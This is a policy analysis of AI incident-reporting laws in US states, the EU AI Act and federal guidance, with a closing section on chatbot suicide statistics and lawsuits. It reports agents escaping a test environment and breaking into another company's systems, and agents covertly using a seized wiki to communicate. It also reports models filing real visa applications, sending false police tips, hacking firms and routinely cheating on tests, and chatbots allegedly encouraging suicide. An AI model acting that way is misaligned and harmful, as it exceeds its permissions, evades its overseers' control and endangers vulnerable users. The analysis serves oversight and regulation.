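Outsiders can't check what companies have filed in California because the reports are exempt from public records requests and the first anonymised summary isn't due until 2027. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said at the hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. If the first summary contains no incidents, readers won't know whether nothing serious happened, serious events fell outside the law's definition, or companies failed to report them.

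### Knowing the answer before filing the report

Arnold and Llerena's main objection is that a developer often can't tell whether an incident qualifies until someone has investigated it. They argue that a report should start the investigation, and that these laws instead make the report depend on the investigation's findings.

By 21 July, OpenAI knew that its models had left a closed environment and entered another company's systems. To apply the deception clause, it also had to know whether the models had concealed their actions and what the episode implied about the risk of a catastrophe. Outside specialists with privileged access did not publish an answer about concealment until late August, and reasonable people still disagree about the risk.

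The report itself contains very little. A developer must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies and a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and the California and New York forms also record whether the incident involved internal use of a model. A company therefore has to complete a difficult legal analysis to file a few sentences. It doesn't have to report how it detected the incident, how long it took to respond, or whether similar incidents had happened before, all of which Arnold and Llerena would want to know.

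The three states differ more on timing:

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Starts when the developer | Discovers the incident | Determines that it occurred, or has facts supporting a reasonable belief that it did | Has facts supporting a reasonable belief that it occurred |
| First anonymised summary | From January 2027 | From January 2028 | By January 2029 |

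The newer rules are in the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. In all three states, a developer must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury.

"Reasonable belief" is an improvement on "discovers" because a company can't postpone the deadline by declining to reach a conclusion. But the belief still has to cover every element of the definition. Suppose a developer thinks each of the three elements of the deception clause is 75% likely to apply. If those judgments are independent, the chance that all three apply is only 42%. The developer could honestly believe that each element is probably met and that the incident probably isn't reportable.

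The rules for cars and drugs avoid this by relying on facts or allegations that a company has on the first day. On 21 July, OpenAI could already have answered a factual question, such as whether one of its models had entered an outside system without permission.

Arnold and Llerena would keep deception and loss of control as sufficient grounds for a report, but would also require reports of events that are unexpected, that indicate advanced abilities in areas such as biology and hacking, or that reveal a failure of safety or security. The Hugging Face breach would have met several of these criteria. But "unexpected" is also a matter of judgment, and a company that wanted to avoid reporting could claim that it had expected the event. Arnold and Llerena therefore want regulators to be able to refine the criteria by rulemaking and to investigate after they receive a report.

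GovAI would likewise extend mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. It also wants rules on what data developers must preserve, and independent investigations of sufficiently serious cases, so that the company concerned can't decide the scope of the inquiry, as OpenAI did.

### The case for a narrow trigger

A broader trigger could produce far more reports than a small state office can read. METR, which evaluates models for several developers, found that AI models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks, as Arnold and Llerena note. If every attempt to get around a test's restrictions were reportable, the few that reached outside systems could be missed among thousands that didn't. Drug trials already have this problem. The risk of too many reports is a good reason to exclude cheating that stays inside the test environment,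 but a poor reason to exclude a break-in at another company.

Cost influenced the California law from the start. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the bill's supporters narrowed it to address opponents' concerns. They dropped a requirement for independent audits, excluded models below the computing threshold, and raised the revenue threshold for "large" developers, which have extra duties, from $100 million to $500 million. OpenAI lobbied against the bill, warning that early-stage companies often can't absorb costs that large firms can.

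After the breach, OpenAI asked California to extend its law to require monitoring of models during training and evaluation for serious incidents such as break-ins (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such requirements might be necessary but could also protect OpenAI from smaller competitors. OpenAI says that tightening security during training and testing has taken substantial engineering work and delayed its research.

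Monitoring is therefore expensive, but a report with a date and a short description takes little effort to write. The cost argument applies much more strongly to OpenAI's proposal than to a broader reporting trigger. Arnold and Llerena similarly suggest broad criteria for brief reports and narrow ones for more demanding disclosures. For all but the few emergencies, they would also accept slower or periodic reporting so that engineers can fix the problem first.

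Companies also worry about who will read a candid report. Hoefer (2026) points out in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that an account of which safeguard failed, and what engineers knew at the time, would be as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next incident. The states' exemptions from public records requests provide some protection. But Illinois requires developers to send each report to the state's attorney general as well as its emergency agency, which makes it hard to treat the report purely as a safety document. GovAI suggests experimenting with safe harbours, which would legally protect companies that report early and honestly.

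The most serious concern is that a reporting duty can discourage developers from looking for incidents, as it can with carmakers. A broader trigger makes this worse, because careful monitoring then produces more reports. A narrow trigger reduces the number of discoveries that harm the company, but it doesn't remove the incentive to avoid looking. The remedy is a minimum monitoring standard for every developer, which is an argument for something like OpenAI's proposal despite its drawbacks.

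Matias and Zhang think the laws are too narrow in a different way, because a threshold based on computing power is a poor guide to what an agent can do once somebody gives it tools and access. They cite University of Toronto researchers who showed in June that freely available models running on local computers could power a self-spreading worm. The states' definition wouldn't cover such a worm's escape unless a frontier model was involved.

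California's legislators may revisit these choices. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the breach if Governor Gavin Newsom hadn't vetoed it in 2024. At a hearing in October, lawmakers called for a "comprehensive" set of AI safeguards (Leathley, 2026, *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations*). *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes SB 53 as a first step meant to generate evidence and says California needs to ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

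### Twenty visa applications

In October Anthropic disclosed an incident that did not involve a break-in. A model it was testing was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. Hoefer recounts that when the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted it there. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications, one in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them and said its systems were never compromised.

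The states' definition almost certainly doesn't cover this, because nobody was hurt and there is no sign in the published accounts that the model deceived Anthropic. But safety engineers want to hear about this kind of near miss, because the same mistake could do damage if the practice form were for a bank transfer or a prescription.

Such events can also go unreported for months. Anthropic informed the State Department of the applications on 8 October, about five months after the first one. Another of its models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected the tip in late September and reported it to the police in early October. Fischer and Presta describe two similar delays. OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that an agent had breached the government's Medicare statistics portal, and then sent the notice to a general public inbox by email.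 Google took almost two months to disclose that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only when a newspaper asked.

A short deadline would have helped in the Australian case, because OpenAI already knew about the breach. It would have helped much less in the Philadelphia case, where most of the delay came before Anthropic noticed anything. Under California's rule, the 15 days would have started in late September.

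Many of these incidents became public only after the Hugging Face breach gave developers a reason to search their records. Matias and Zhang note that developers quickly found similar incidents that nobody had discovered or disclosed. OpenAI revealed six more in September when it introduced its own reporting framework (Wheatley, 2026, *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'*). A chart of incidents by date of disclosure would therefore show a surge in autumn 2026, even if models had misbehaved at a constant rate all year. Plotting incidents by the date they happened would help, but the chart would still show too few in recent months until companies finished searching.

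### What the White House demanded

On 4 October President Trump named the leaders of a new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force. Five days later, after the news about the visa applications, the task force told developers to report any incident with their models at once and to put right the damage promptly. It called this a national security obligation, not a voluntary step.

It isn't clear what obliges companies to meet the Trump administration's demand for incident reports. Stan (2026), in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, reports that the task force has no statutory authority. Aydogan (2026), in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*, found that the statement specified no enforcement mechanism or penalties. Published accounts of the demand also don't define an incident, so a company couldn't tell from them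 whether a failed escape attempt counts. Companies that depend on the government's goodwill may comply anyway, but no federal law clearly requires them to, as Fischer and Presta wrote seven weeks later.

Afterwards, at its first formal meeting in mid-October, the task force asked Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Department of War, to design a process for companies to report breaches, hacks and other incidents. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, quotes the task force's warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, an undated page from a software vendor and so a weak source, reports that the task force has urged agencies to limit the regulatory liability of companies that report critical incidents. Limiting that liability would address the worry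 about candid reports, though it wouldn't stop private lawsuits.

The day after the meeting, three federal agencies published more precise definitions in voluntary guidance. In Hoefer's summary, a "control incident" occurs when an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that compromise the limits or oversight its operator put in place. It counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. A near miss is an event that stopped short of a control incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

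By this definition, the Hugging Face breach was clearly a control incident, and the visa applications look like one too. The guidance removes the harm threshold that excluded both from the state laws. Operators still have to investigate, which may take days, because an action doesn't count if the primary cause was an outsider manipulating the agent, for example with instructions hidden on a web page. Counts of control incidents will therefore omit attacks in which criminals take over an agent, and a regulator interested in total harm would have to add those from another source.

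The voluntary guidance could become binding indirectly. California and New York can accept a federal guidance document in place of their own reporting rules if its standards for reporting critical safety incidents are at least substantially equivalent. A developer that chose to comply through the federal document would break state law if it then failed to follow the federal standards. Illinois has a similar provision. No state appears to have accepted the October guidance, and a document that only recommends reporting might not qualify. If a state did accept it, a definition without a harm threshold could become part of state law before Congress acts.

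### No duty to report exposure

None of the three state laws requires developers to report how much anyone uses their models. Before releasing a model, a developer must publish its release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions, but not the number of users or tasks. Incident reports don't have to include usage either. California and New York will be able to separate incidents in internal use from the rest, but they won't have the usage figures needed to turn either count into a rate.

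The federal measures don't fill the gap. Hoefer's list of practices from the October guidance includes tamper-resistant logs, reconstructing what the agents did and analyzing root causes, but not usage totals. Members of Congress had put forward three major proposals on frontier AI by 4 December, none of which is law. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, while leaving stronger state laws in place. None of those main provisions requires exposure figures to be reported, although a regulator with such powers could presumably ask for them.

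Without them, even a complete count is hard to interpret. If Anthropic ran its form-filling test 200 times, 20 stray applications would mean the model went wrong in one run out of ten. If it ran the test two million times, the rate would be one in 100,000. The first rate would suggest that the model routinely ignores the limits of its task, and the second that the failure is rare and might take a lot of testing to reproduce.

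The investigation of the Hugging Face breach produced one figure of this kind. If the 700 agents that joined the attack were all among the 1,200 that found the message board, about 58% of those that found it took part. The investigators could count both groups because OpenAI gave them its logs. A state office with only the short report that SB 53 requires could not have calculated this percentage.

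California already requires large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, and New York and Illinois will require the same. Adding exposure data to each summary, as a number of test runs or agent-hours, would be a small change, though no state has proposed it. It would give regulators a denominator for incident rates in internal use, where both the Hugging Face breach and the visa applications occurred.

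## The EU AI Act's causal link: harm caused "directly or indirectly"

The European Union's AI Act has two duties to report serious incidents. One covers high-risk AI systems, such as tools that screen job applicants or assess loans, and companies don't yet have to comply with it. The other covers the most capable general-purpose models and has applied since August 2025. Both are contribution rules, meaning a company has to report only if its AI may have helped cause a harm.

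Article 3(49) of the Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly" leads to one of four kinds of harm:

- a person's death or serious harm to health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

### When the clock starts

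*Article 73* of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to report serious incidents to the national regulator. The provider must report immediately after it establishes a causal link between the system and the incident, or "the reasonable likelihood of such a link", and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of the incident. For a death, it must report as soon as it suspects a link, and within ten days. The limit is two days for a disruption of infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", which harms people's collective interests in several EU countries. The provider can file an incomplete report first and add the rest later.

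It is unclear when the 15-day limit starts. Suppose a lift crashes on 1 March, wrecking the lift but injuring nobody, and on 20 March an engineer finds that its AI safety controller probably caused the crash. If the provider became "aware of the serious incident" when it heard about the crash on 1 March, it had to report by 16 March, before anyone knew the cause. But a crash is a serious incident only if the AI led to it. On that reading, the provider became aware on 20 March and has until 4 April, so a slow investigation postpones the deadline.

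The earlier deadline fits better with the words "in any event" and with the option of filing an incomplete report. It would also make the rule more like a presence rule, because providers would have to report some serious harms before anyone had linked those harms to the AI.

Deployers often learn of a harm first. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025), the European Commission's draft guidance gives them 24 hours to inform the provider. If they can't reach the provider, they take over its reporting duties.

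The provider must then investigate, but until it has told the authorities, it can't change the system in a way that might affect later analysis of the cause. The draft gives software updates and changes to log files as examples. The restriction helps preserve the evidence needed to replay an AI agent's actions.

### A person between the output and the harm

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act*, published in September 2025, explains what counts as a cause. An incident or malfunction is a cause if, without it, "the harm in its concrete form would not have occurred". Lawyers call this a but-for test. The draft gives four examples of indirect causes:

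- A system misreads a medical image, and a doctor relies on it to make a wrong diagnosis or treatment decision.
- A system wrongly classes a patient as low risk, so a doctor misses a condition that would otherwise have been easy to find.
- A credit-scoring system wrongly marks a person as unreliable, and a lender refuses a loan.
- A recruitment system discards qualified applicants because of their gender or ethnicity, and the employer considers only those who remain.

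In each case a person or organisation acts on the AI's output before the harm occurs. The provider therefore can't avoid reporting just because a human made the final decision.

The but-for test is harder to apply when the doctor might have made the same mistake anyway. Suppose doctors miss 10% of tumours when an AI tool correctly highlights them, and 25% when it wrongly marks the scan as clear. Among 100 patients with tumours and a wrong result, doctors miss 25 tumours, about ten of which they would have missed even with a correct result. For any one of the 25 patients, the chance that the tool's error made the difference is:

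**(25 − 10) ÷ 25 = 60%**

If doctors miss 15% of tumours even when the tool highlights them, the chance that the tool's error caused a given miss falls to 40%. In general, the chance that an error caused the harm exceeds 50% only if the error more than doubles the risk of that harm.

The draft doesn't make clear how likely the link has to be. It refers to harm that was "reasonably likely" and harm that was "more probable" not to have occurred without the error. A provider that required a probability above 50% would report none of the 25 cases in the second example, although its tool caused about ten of them. With a lower threshold, closer to the "reasonable possibility" in drug rules, it would report all 25.

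Two of the Commission's examples also wouldn't normally be reportable under Article 73. Diagnostic AI is usually a medical device, and Article 73 requires reports on medical devices only for breaches of fundamental rights, so the provider would normally report a missed tumour under the device rules instead. The credit example describes one refused loan, which wouldn't qualify because the draft says elsewhere that a breach of fundamental rights is reportable only if it significantly interferes with those rights "on a large scale". A scoring system that excluded everyone in a neighbourhood could qualify.

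Freshfields explains that a similar limit applies to many high-risk systems whose providers already have equivalent reporting duties, for example under the EU's cybersecurity or financial rules. This spares companies from reporting the same harm twice. But anyone counting all the serious harms linked to AI in the EU will have to combine reports from several regulators, whose forms may not identify the AI.

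### When the user makes a mistake

The draft excludes incidents due to "wrong, unexpected use and unexpected errors by the system-users" but includes "reasonably foreseeable misuse". The US rule for medical devices is broader because it covers user error whether or not it was expected.

Whether the exclusion applies depends on what a provider should expect. A hurried doctor who accepts a wrong reading makes a very predictable error. If providers could call it unexpected, the exclusion would rule out the Commission's own examples of indirect causes. The exclusion would much more plausibly cover a doctor who used a tool for adult X-rays on an animal.

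A provider deciding whether to report has an incentive to call a user's error unexpected. It may also need to learn about unexpected errors, because a confusing screen can lead many users to make the same mistake. By the time the provider hears of a tenth case, the error is no longer unexpected, but it may not have reported the first nine.

### Still a draft, with later dates

The Act required the Commission to issue guidance by 2 August 2025. The Commission published a draft on 26 September and asked for comments until 7 November (European Commission, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). It appears not to have published a final version. *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, a page from Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, reflects the 2026 amendments and still lists the guidance as a draft.

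Those amendments are in the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026. They postpone the main rules for high-risk systems to two dates:

| Type of high-risk system | New date |
|---|---|
| Systems for listed uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems that are regulated products, or safety components of them | 2 August 2028 |

The Omnibus doesn't mention Article 73 when it sets these dates. On a literal reading, the reporting duty has therefore applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general start date. But the duty covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk are among those the Omnibus postpones. Latvijas Banka sensibly gives the two later dates for the reporting duty as well.

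The delay came mainly because companies didn't have the technical standards they needed to comply. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, says that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one of the standards for high-risk systems in October 2026 and were still working on the rest.

Most systems already on the market before the new dates will stay outside the rules unless their designs change significantly. Including their use in an incident rate would therefore make the rate too low. If employers use 1,000 recruitment systems equally often and only 200 are new or significantly changed, only incidents involving those 200 must be reported. Dividing the number of reports by the use of all 1,000 would give only a fifth of the rate for the covered systems.

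The Omnibus also changes who receives some reports. If a company builds a high-risk system on its own general-purpose model, it will usually report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises such models. The same applies to high-risk systems within very large online platforms and search engines.

### The duty already in force

Article 55 covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for the most capable models, whose failures could have large effects across the EU. Their providers must track, document and report relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures "without undue delay", as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. As with drug and device reports, filing a report isn't an admission of wrongdoing.

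The Act doesn't turn "undue delay" into a number of days. A voluntary code of practice does, with deadlines that depend on the harm:

| Harm | High-risk systems, Article 73 | General-purpose models, code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | Not listed separately | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
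| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days | 15 days |

Under the code, the reporting deadline runs from when a provider learns that its model was involved, which is clearer than Article 73's "aware of the serious incident". But the developer of an open-weight model may never learn this, so its deadline may never start.

The code also counts cybersecurity breaches as a harm, which Article 3(49) doesn't. A company that hadn't signed the code could therefore argue that a breach was reportable only if it led to one of the article's four listed harms. OpenAI has signed the code.

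Since August 2026, the Commission has also been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to €15 million or 3% of their yearly global turnover, whichever is greater. A provider that takes the narrow view of its duty therefore risks a fine as well as criticism.

### Why the Hugging Face breach was reportable

OpenAI told the AI Office about the July breach, which California officials considered outside their state's law. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the breach was reportable under the EU Act but that future incidents may not be. At least two facts strengthened the case for reporting.

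One was the nature of the harm. The agents broke into another company's systems, which fits the code's category of a serious cybersecurity breach even though nobody was injured. If the agents had left the test environment without affecting anyone else's systems, OpenAI would have had a much better argument that no serious incident had occurred.

The other was that the agents ran on two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model that OpenAI said it had never released. OpenAI said the research model was chiefly responsible for the breach. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* explains that Article 55 applies once a provider has placed a model on the market. If the research model had acted alone, OpenAI could have argued that it had no duty to report.

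The but-for test makes this even harder. If the unreleased model could have completed the attack without GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.6 Sol's actions might not count as a cause. Investigators would have to work out which model took each important step and whether the other would have taken it anyway. It makes little sense for a duty to report a break-in to depend on the answer, since the victim suffers the same harm either way.

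Some lawyers think the Act also covers unreleased models. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that companies can't assume a model is outside the Act just because they keep it in-house. This reading would suit incident reporting, because developers test their most capable models internally before release. But a company shouldn't have to settle a dispute about whether an in-house model counts as being on the market before it knows whether to report a cyberattack.

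### The German wiki

OpenAI also filed a report about an event that fits the Act's list of harms much less well. In the spring, its agents took over a dormant German-language wiki and used it for two months to message one another, producing about 18,000 posts. OpenAI publicly confirmed the incident on 5 September, calling it a case of misalignment, and the Commission later confirmed that it had received a report.

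TNW notes that nobody had stolen anything or shown any measurable harm. The wiki wasn't critical infrastructure, and no one was reported injured. The agents did alter someone else's website, but whether this was serious harm to property would depend on things like whether the owner could restore it. The incident might have been a cybersecurity breach if the agents had bypassed access controls, but the code's five-day deadline applies only to serious breaches.

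Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, suggests that the Act may not have required OpenAI's report. Neither OpenAI nor the Commission has said which obligation the report was meant to satisfy. OpenAI may have concluded that it had a duty to report, or decided that filing an unnecessary report was safer than omitting a required one. The filing therefore doesn't settle where the threshold lies.

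It also doesn't show whether OpenAI met a deadline. The Commission wouldn't say when the report arrived. TNW cites Reuters reporting that OpenAI's leadership had known about the incident for weeks before announcing it. A report filed after the announcement could therefore have missed even a 15-day limit, if one applied.

Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that OpenAI filed no formal report about another security incident, known as RubyGems, although the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company. It adds that the law isn't entirely clear about how severe an incident must be to require a report. A count of formal reports would include the wiki and miss RubyGems, but it wouldn't show which was worse. Fischer and Presta write that companies now decide "how, when, and what to report".

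Outside researchers, not OpenAI's monitors or the AI Office, discovered the wiki takeover. A clearer definition of harm wouldn't have helped OpenAI or the AI Office find it. The company should also be required to look for such events, and outsiders need somewhere to report them.

In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent incidents, including how many had happened and where the EU was affected (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Complete formal reports would already have given the Commission much of this information. Uuk also describes an open letter to EU leaders that calls for the ability to check companies' claims, because the most demanding duties rely on what providers declare about themselves.

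### When several systems contribute

The draft guidance for high-risk systems describes incidents as if one system fails once and causes one harm. Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026), in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, argue that this description misses harms that emerge when AI systems interact or many small events add up.

Fuel-pricing algorithms in Germany reportedly reacted to one another and raised prices without any explicit agreement. In the 2010 "Flash Crash", automated trading systems reacted to each other and shares lost nearly a trillion dollars in value within minutes. In such cases, each program may do what its designer intended. The draft describes an incident as an unplanned deviation in performance, so a provider could say that its own system did not deviate.

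Rewriting the guidance to recognise interactions wouldn't by itself make either event reportable, because fuel pricing and share trading aren't on the Act's list of high-risk uses, and higher prices aren't among the four listed harms. These examples therefore don't quite show that the causal test is the main obstacle.

The but-for test can work for some chains of failures. Suppose one AI system sends a false forecast of electricity demand, and another relies on it and overloads a substation, destroying equipment that will take years to replace. The damage wouldn't have happened without the false forecast, so the first system's provider must report. The second system's provider must also report if its system should have rejected the forecast.

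The test works badly when either of two failures would have caused the harm on its own. If two systems each send a command that would destroy the substation, removing one command wouldn't prevent the damage. On a literal reading of the test, neither command was a cause, so neither provider reports. The words "in its concrete form" may help if the second command worsened or hastened the damage, but not if it changed nothing. Asking whether each failure would have been sufficient on its own would close this gap.

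Fernández Ashman and colleagues also describe a cyberattack that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. The attackers split their work into tasks that looked harmless, so Anthropic's model Claude carried them out without detecting the overall purpose. No single task would clearly have been a reportable incident under the draft guidance. But that guidance excludes general-purpose models, which fall under the code of practice, and the code covers serious cybersecurity breaches. The provider can report the whole attack under the code if it connects the tasks.

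Cumulative harm is a more serious gap for high-risk systems. Suppose a recruitment tool used by 400 employers rejects five applicants at each one because of their ethnicity. Five rejections may look like chance to any one employer, but together they affect 2,000 people. The draft would probably treat this as a large-scale breach of fundamental rights. The provider will discover the pattern only if it combines results from its customers, and Article 73 has no equivalent of the medical device rule that makes a significant rise in minor incidents reportable.

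Fernández Ashman and colleagues want the guidance to cover interactions and cumulative harm explicitly, and to give users, researchers and whistleblowers a way to report. The wiki case especially supports the last proposal. The Act lets people complain that a company has broken the Act's rules, and the AI Office can investigate, but an outsider who finds a strange event may not know whether anyone has broken a rule.

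There is still a good argument for asking each provider about its own system. A provider can inspect its own logs but usually not those of every other system involved. If 20 companies' agents take part in one market failure and all must report any harm the interaction might have contributed to, the regulator could receive 20 incomplete accounts of the same event. US crash reporting produced similar duplicates when several companies were responsible for one robotaxi.

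It would be better to ask providers a simple question and make the authorities responsible for connecting the answers. Article 73 already requires national authorities to notify the Commission immediately of every serious incident, so the Commission could look for connections between them. Each report would need to name the other AI systems involved, as drug reports name the patient's other medicines. Some interactions would still go undetected, but a company wouldn't have to understand the whole causal chain before filing.

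### The forms and the missing denominator

The Commission has separate reporting templates for high-risk systems and general-purpose models. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* says that the general-purpose template, published on 4 November 2025, follows the information required by the code of practice. The code requires providers to report the dates, the harm and who suffered it, the chain of events, the model's role, the root cause and the company's response. They must also report any related patterns they have detected, which can include near misses. The report doesn't have to include how many people use the model or how many tasks it performs.

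Article 73 doesn't require usage figures for high-risk systems either. Freshfields' account of the draft template mentions a field for reports filed under other laws, but not one for the number of users or extent of use.

The Commission could collect usage figures separately from incident reports. Providers of high-risk systems must have a plan for monitoring their products after release, and the Omnibus requires the Commission to publish guidance and a template for those plans by 2 September 2027. The template could ask for regular totals of applicants screened or loans assessed, including in periods without incidents, although the Omnibus doesn't require this. If providers gave these figures only in incident reports, the data would leave out every provider with nothing to report, and therefore much of the use needed to calculate a rate for the whole market.

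## Chatbots and self-harm: when almost everyone uses the product

Under a presence rule, coincidental reports increase with the number of people using the product. The number of such reports is manageable for a driving system that is on in a small share of cars, but not for a chatbot that tens of millions of people use every week, as a calculation about suicide shows.

### Seven thousand deaths with no effect

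Suppose 50 million people in the United States use a chatbot each week, and they die by suicide at about the general US rate of 14 per 100,000 a year:

**50,000,000 × 14 ÷ 100,000 = 7,000 deaths a year**

About 135 of the chatbot's US users would die by suicide each week even if the chatbot had no effect on anyone. A rule that counted the chatbot as involved whenever the person had used it within the previous seven days would make most of these deaths reportable, leaving out only people who had stopped using it in their last week. The regulator would receive reports on roughly one in seven US suicides, including those of people who had used the chatbot only for unrelated tasks, such as finding recipes.

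These inputs are realistic. *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps* gives about 49,000 US suicides in 2023, or 14 to 15 per 100,000 people. Lawyers suing OpenAI put ChatGPT's weekly US users at 67.7 million in August 2025, in a filing attached to the Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). With that many users, the expected deaths would rise to about 9,500.

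Shortening the window to one hour would exclude most of these coincidences. If people open the chatbot ten times a week at random moments, the one-hour windows would cover about 6% of the week and leave about 420 coincidental deaths a year. But *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* describes a minority of users who drift into delusions or a suicidal crisis over days or weeks. A one-hour window would also exclude someone whose condition worsened over a month of conversations if they last used the chatbot several hours before dying.

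The calculation assumes that chatbot users have the same suicide rate as everyone else, but people in distress may use chatbots more. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, a review, cites a large study that followed people over time and found that depression and anxiety predicted later dependence on generative AI. If users' suicide rate were 1.5 times the general rate for this reason, 10,500 users would die by suicide each year even if the chatbot caused none of the deaths. If users were healthier than average and their rate were 20% below the general rate, the number would be 5,600.

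This uncertainty makes it very hard to compare observed deaths with expected ones, as drug regulators do. Suppose the chatbot caused 200 deaths a year. Chance would usually move a count of 7,000 by no more than about 160 in either direction, so an excess of 200 would be just large enough to detect. But if the estimated background rate were off by only 3%, the error could hide the whole excess or create a false one.

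### One user in 670

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates that 0.15% of users active in a given week, or about one in 670, have conversations with "explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent". ChatGPT had more than 700 million weekly users at the time, so that is over a million people a week. OpenAI also estimated that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent.

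OpenAI based the estimates on ordinary use of ChatGPT. It wrote detailed definitions of sensitive conversations, had outside mental health experts review the definitions, and used a detection system to find conversations that matched them. It called the result an initial analysis and warned that later figures might not be comparable because its definitions and tools keep changing.

When a system looks for something rare, its false positives can easily outnumber the real cases it finds. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to accept some false positives to find a useful share of the real cases, but it doesn't publish how often its system wrongly flags users or misses real cases. Suppose 1,000 of every million users really express suicidal plans. If the system finds 800 of them and wrongly flags 0.07% of everyone else, it flags about 1,500 people, or 0.15% of users. If engineers then halve the false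 positives, the flagged share falls to about 0.115%, although users are no less distressed.

Even a perfect detector would measure conversations rather than deaths. In the example with 50 million users, 0.15% is 75,000 people a week, more than 550 for every expected death. Some people who die will never have mentioned suicide to a chatbot. The 0.15% figure also can't show what the chatbot contributed, because a user may have been suicidal before the conversation began, and the replies may have helped, harmed or made no difference.

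Converting the weekly share into a yearly one requires knowing how many people appear in it repeatedly. The yearly share would also be 0.15% if the same people showed these signs every week, but nearly 8% if they were different people each week.

The rate of bad replies in these conversations would be better evidence of the chatbot's contribution. OpenAI estimates that its updates cut the rate of replies that fell short of its standards in these conversations by 65%, but it doesn't give the rate itself. A fall from 10% to 3.5% and a fall from 1% to 0.35% are both 65% reductions, but the first leaves ten times as many bad replies. OpenAI also reports that its new model met its standards in 91% of more than 1,000 test conversations, compared with 77% for the previous version. It chose difficult conversations for the test, so the results don't show how often the model fails in ordinary use.

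Clinicians also disagree about what counts as a bad reply. Those who rated the model's responses on mental health, suicide and emotional reliance agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time. A law that required companies to count bad replies would therefore need a common standard and shared practice cases.

*Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* cites a survey of 3,466 US adolescents in which 14.7% said a chatbot had encouraged them to harm themselves. This is almost a hundred times OpenAI's 0.15%, but the two figures don't really conflict, because the survey covered only adolescents, wasn't limited to one week or one product, and relied on respondents' own judgment of what counted as encouragement.

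### What the families allege

Investigators have to know what the chatbot said before they can tell whether it may have contributed to the self-harm or the person just happened to use it. The leading lawsuits therefore rely heavily on conversation records.

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents allege that ChatGPT gave him information about suicide methods and deepened his hopelessness when a trusted person might have urged him to get help (Los Angeles Times, 2025). They also allege that OpenAI could identify dangerous conversations, stop them and flag messages for human review, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*.

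In another case, Zane Shamblin told ChatGPT at about 4 a.m. that it was time to end his life, and he died that morning. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) quotes the alleged reply, in which the chatbot accepted his decision and praised him.

Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, died in April 2026. The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports his family's claim that ChatGPT took on the role of a philosophy mentor and introduced dark ideas unprompted. The family says that he asked it in late March whether he should kill himself, and that it neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services. They allege that in April it helped him schedule social media posts to appear after his death.

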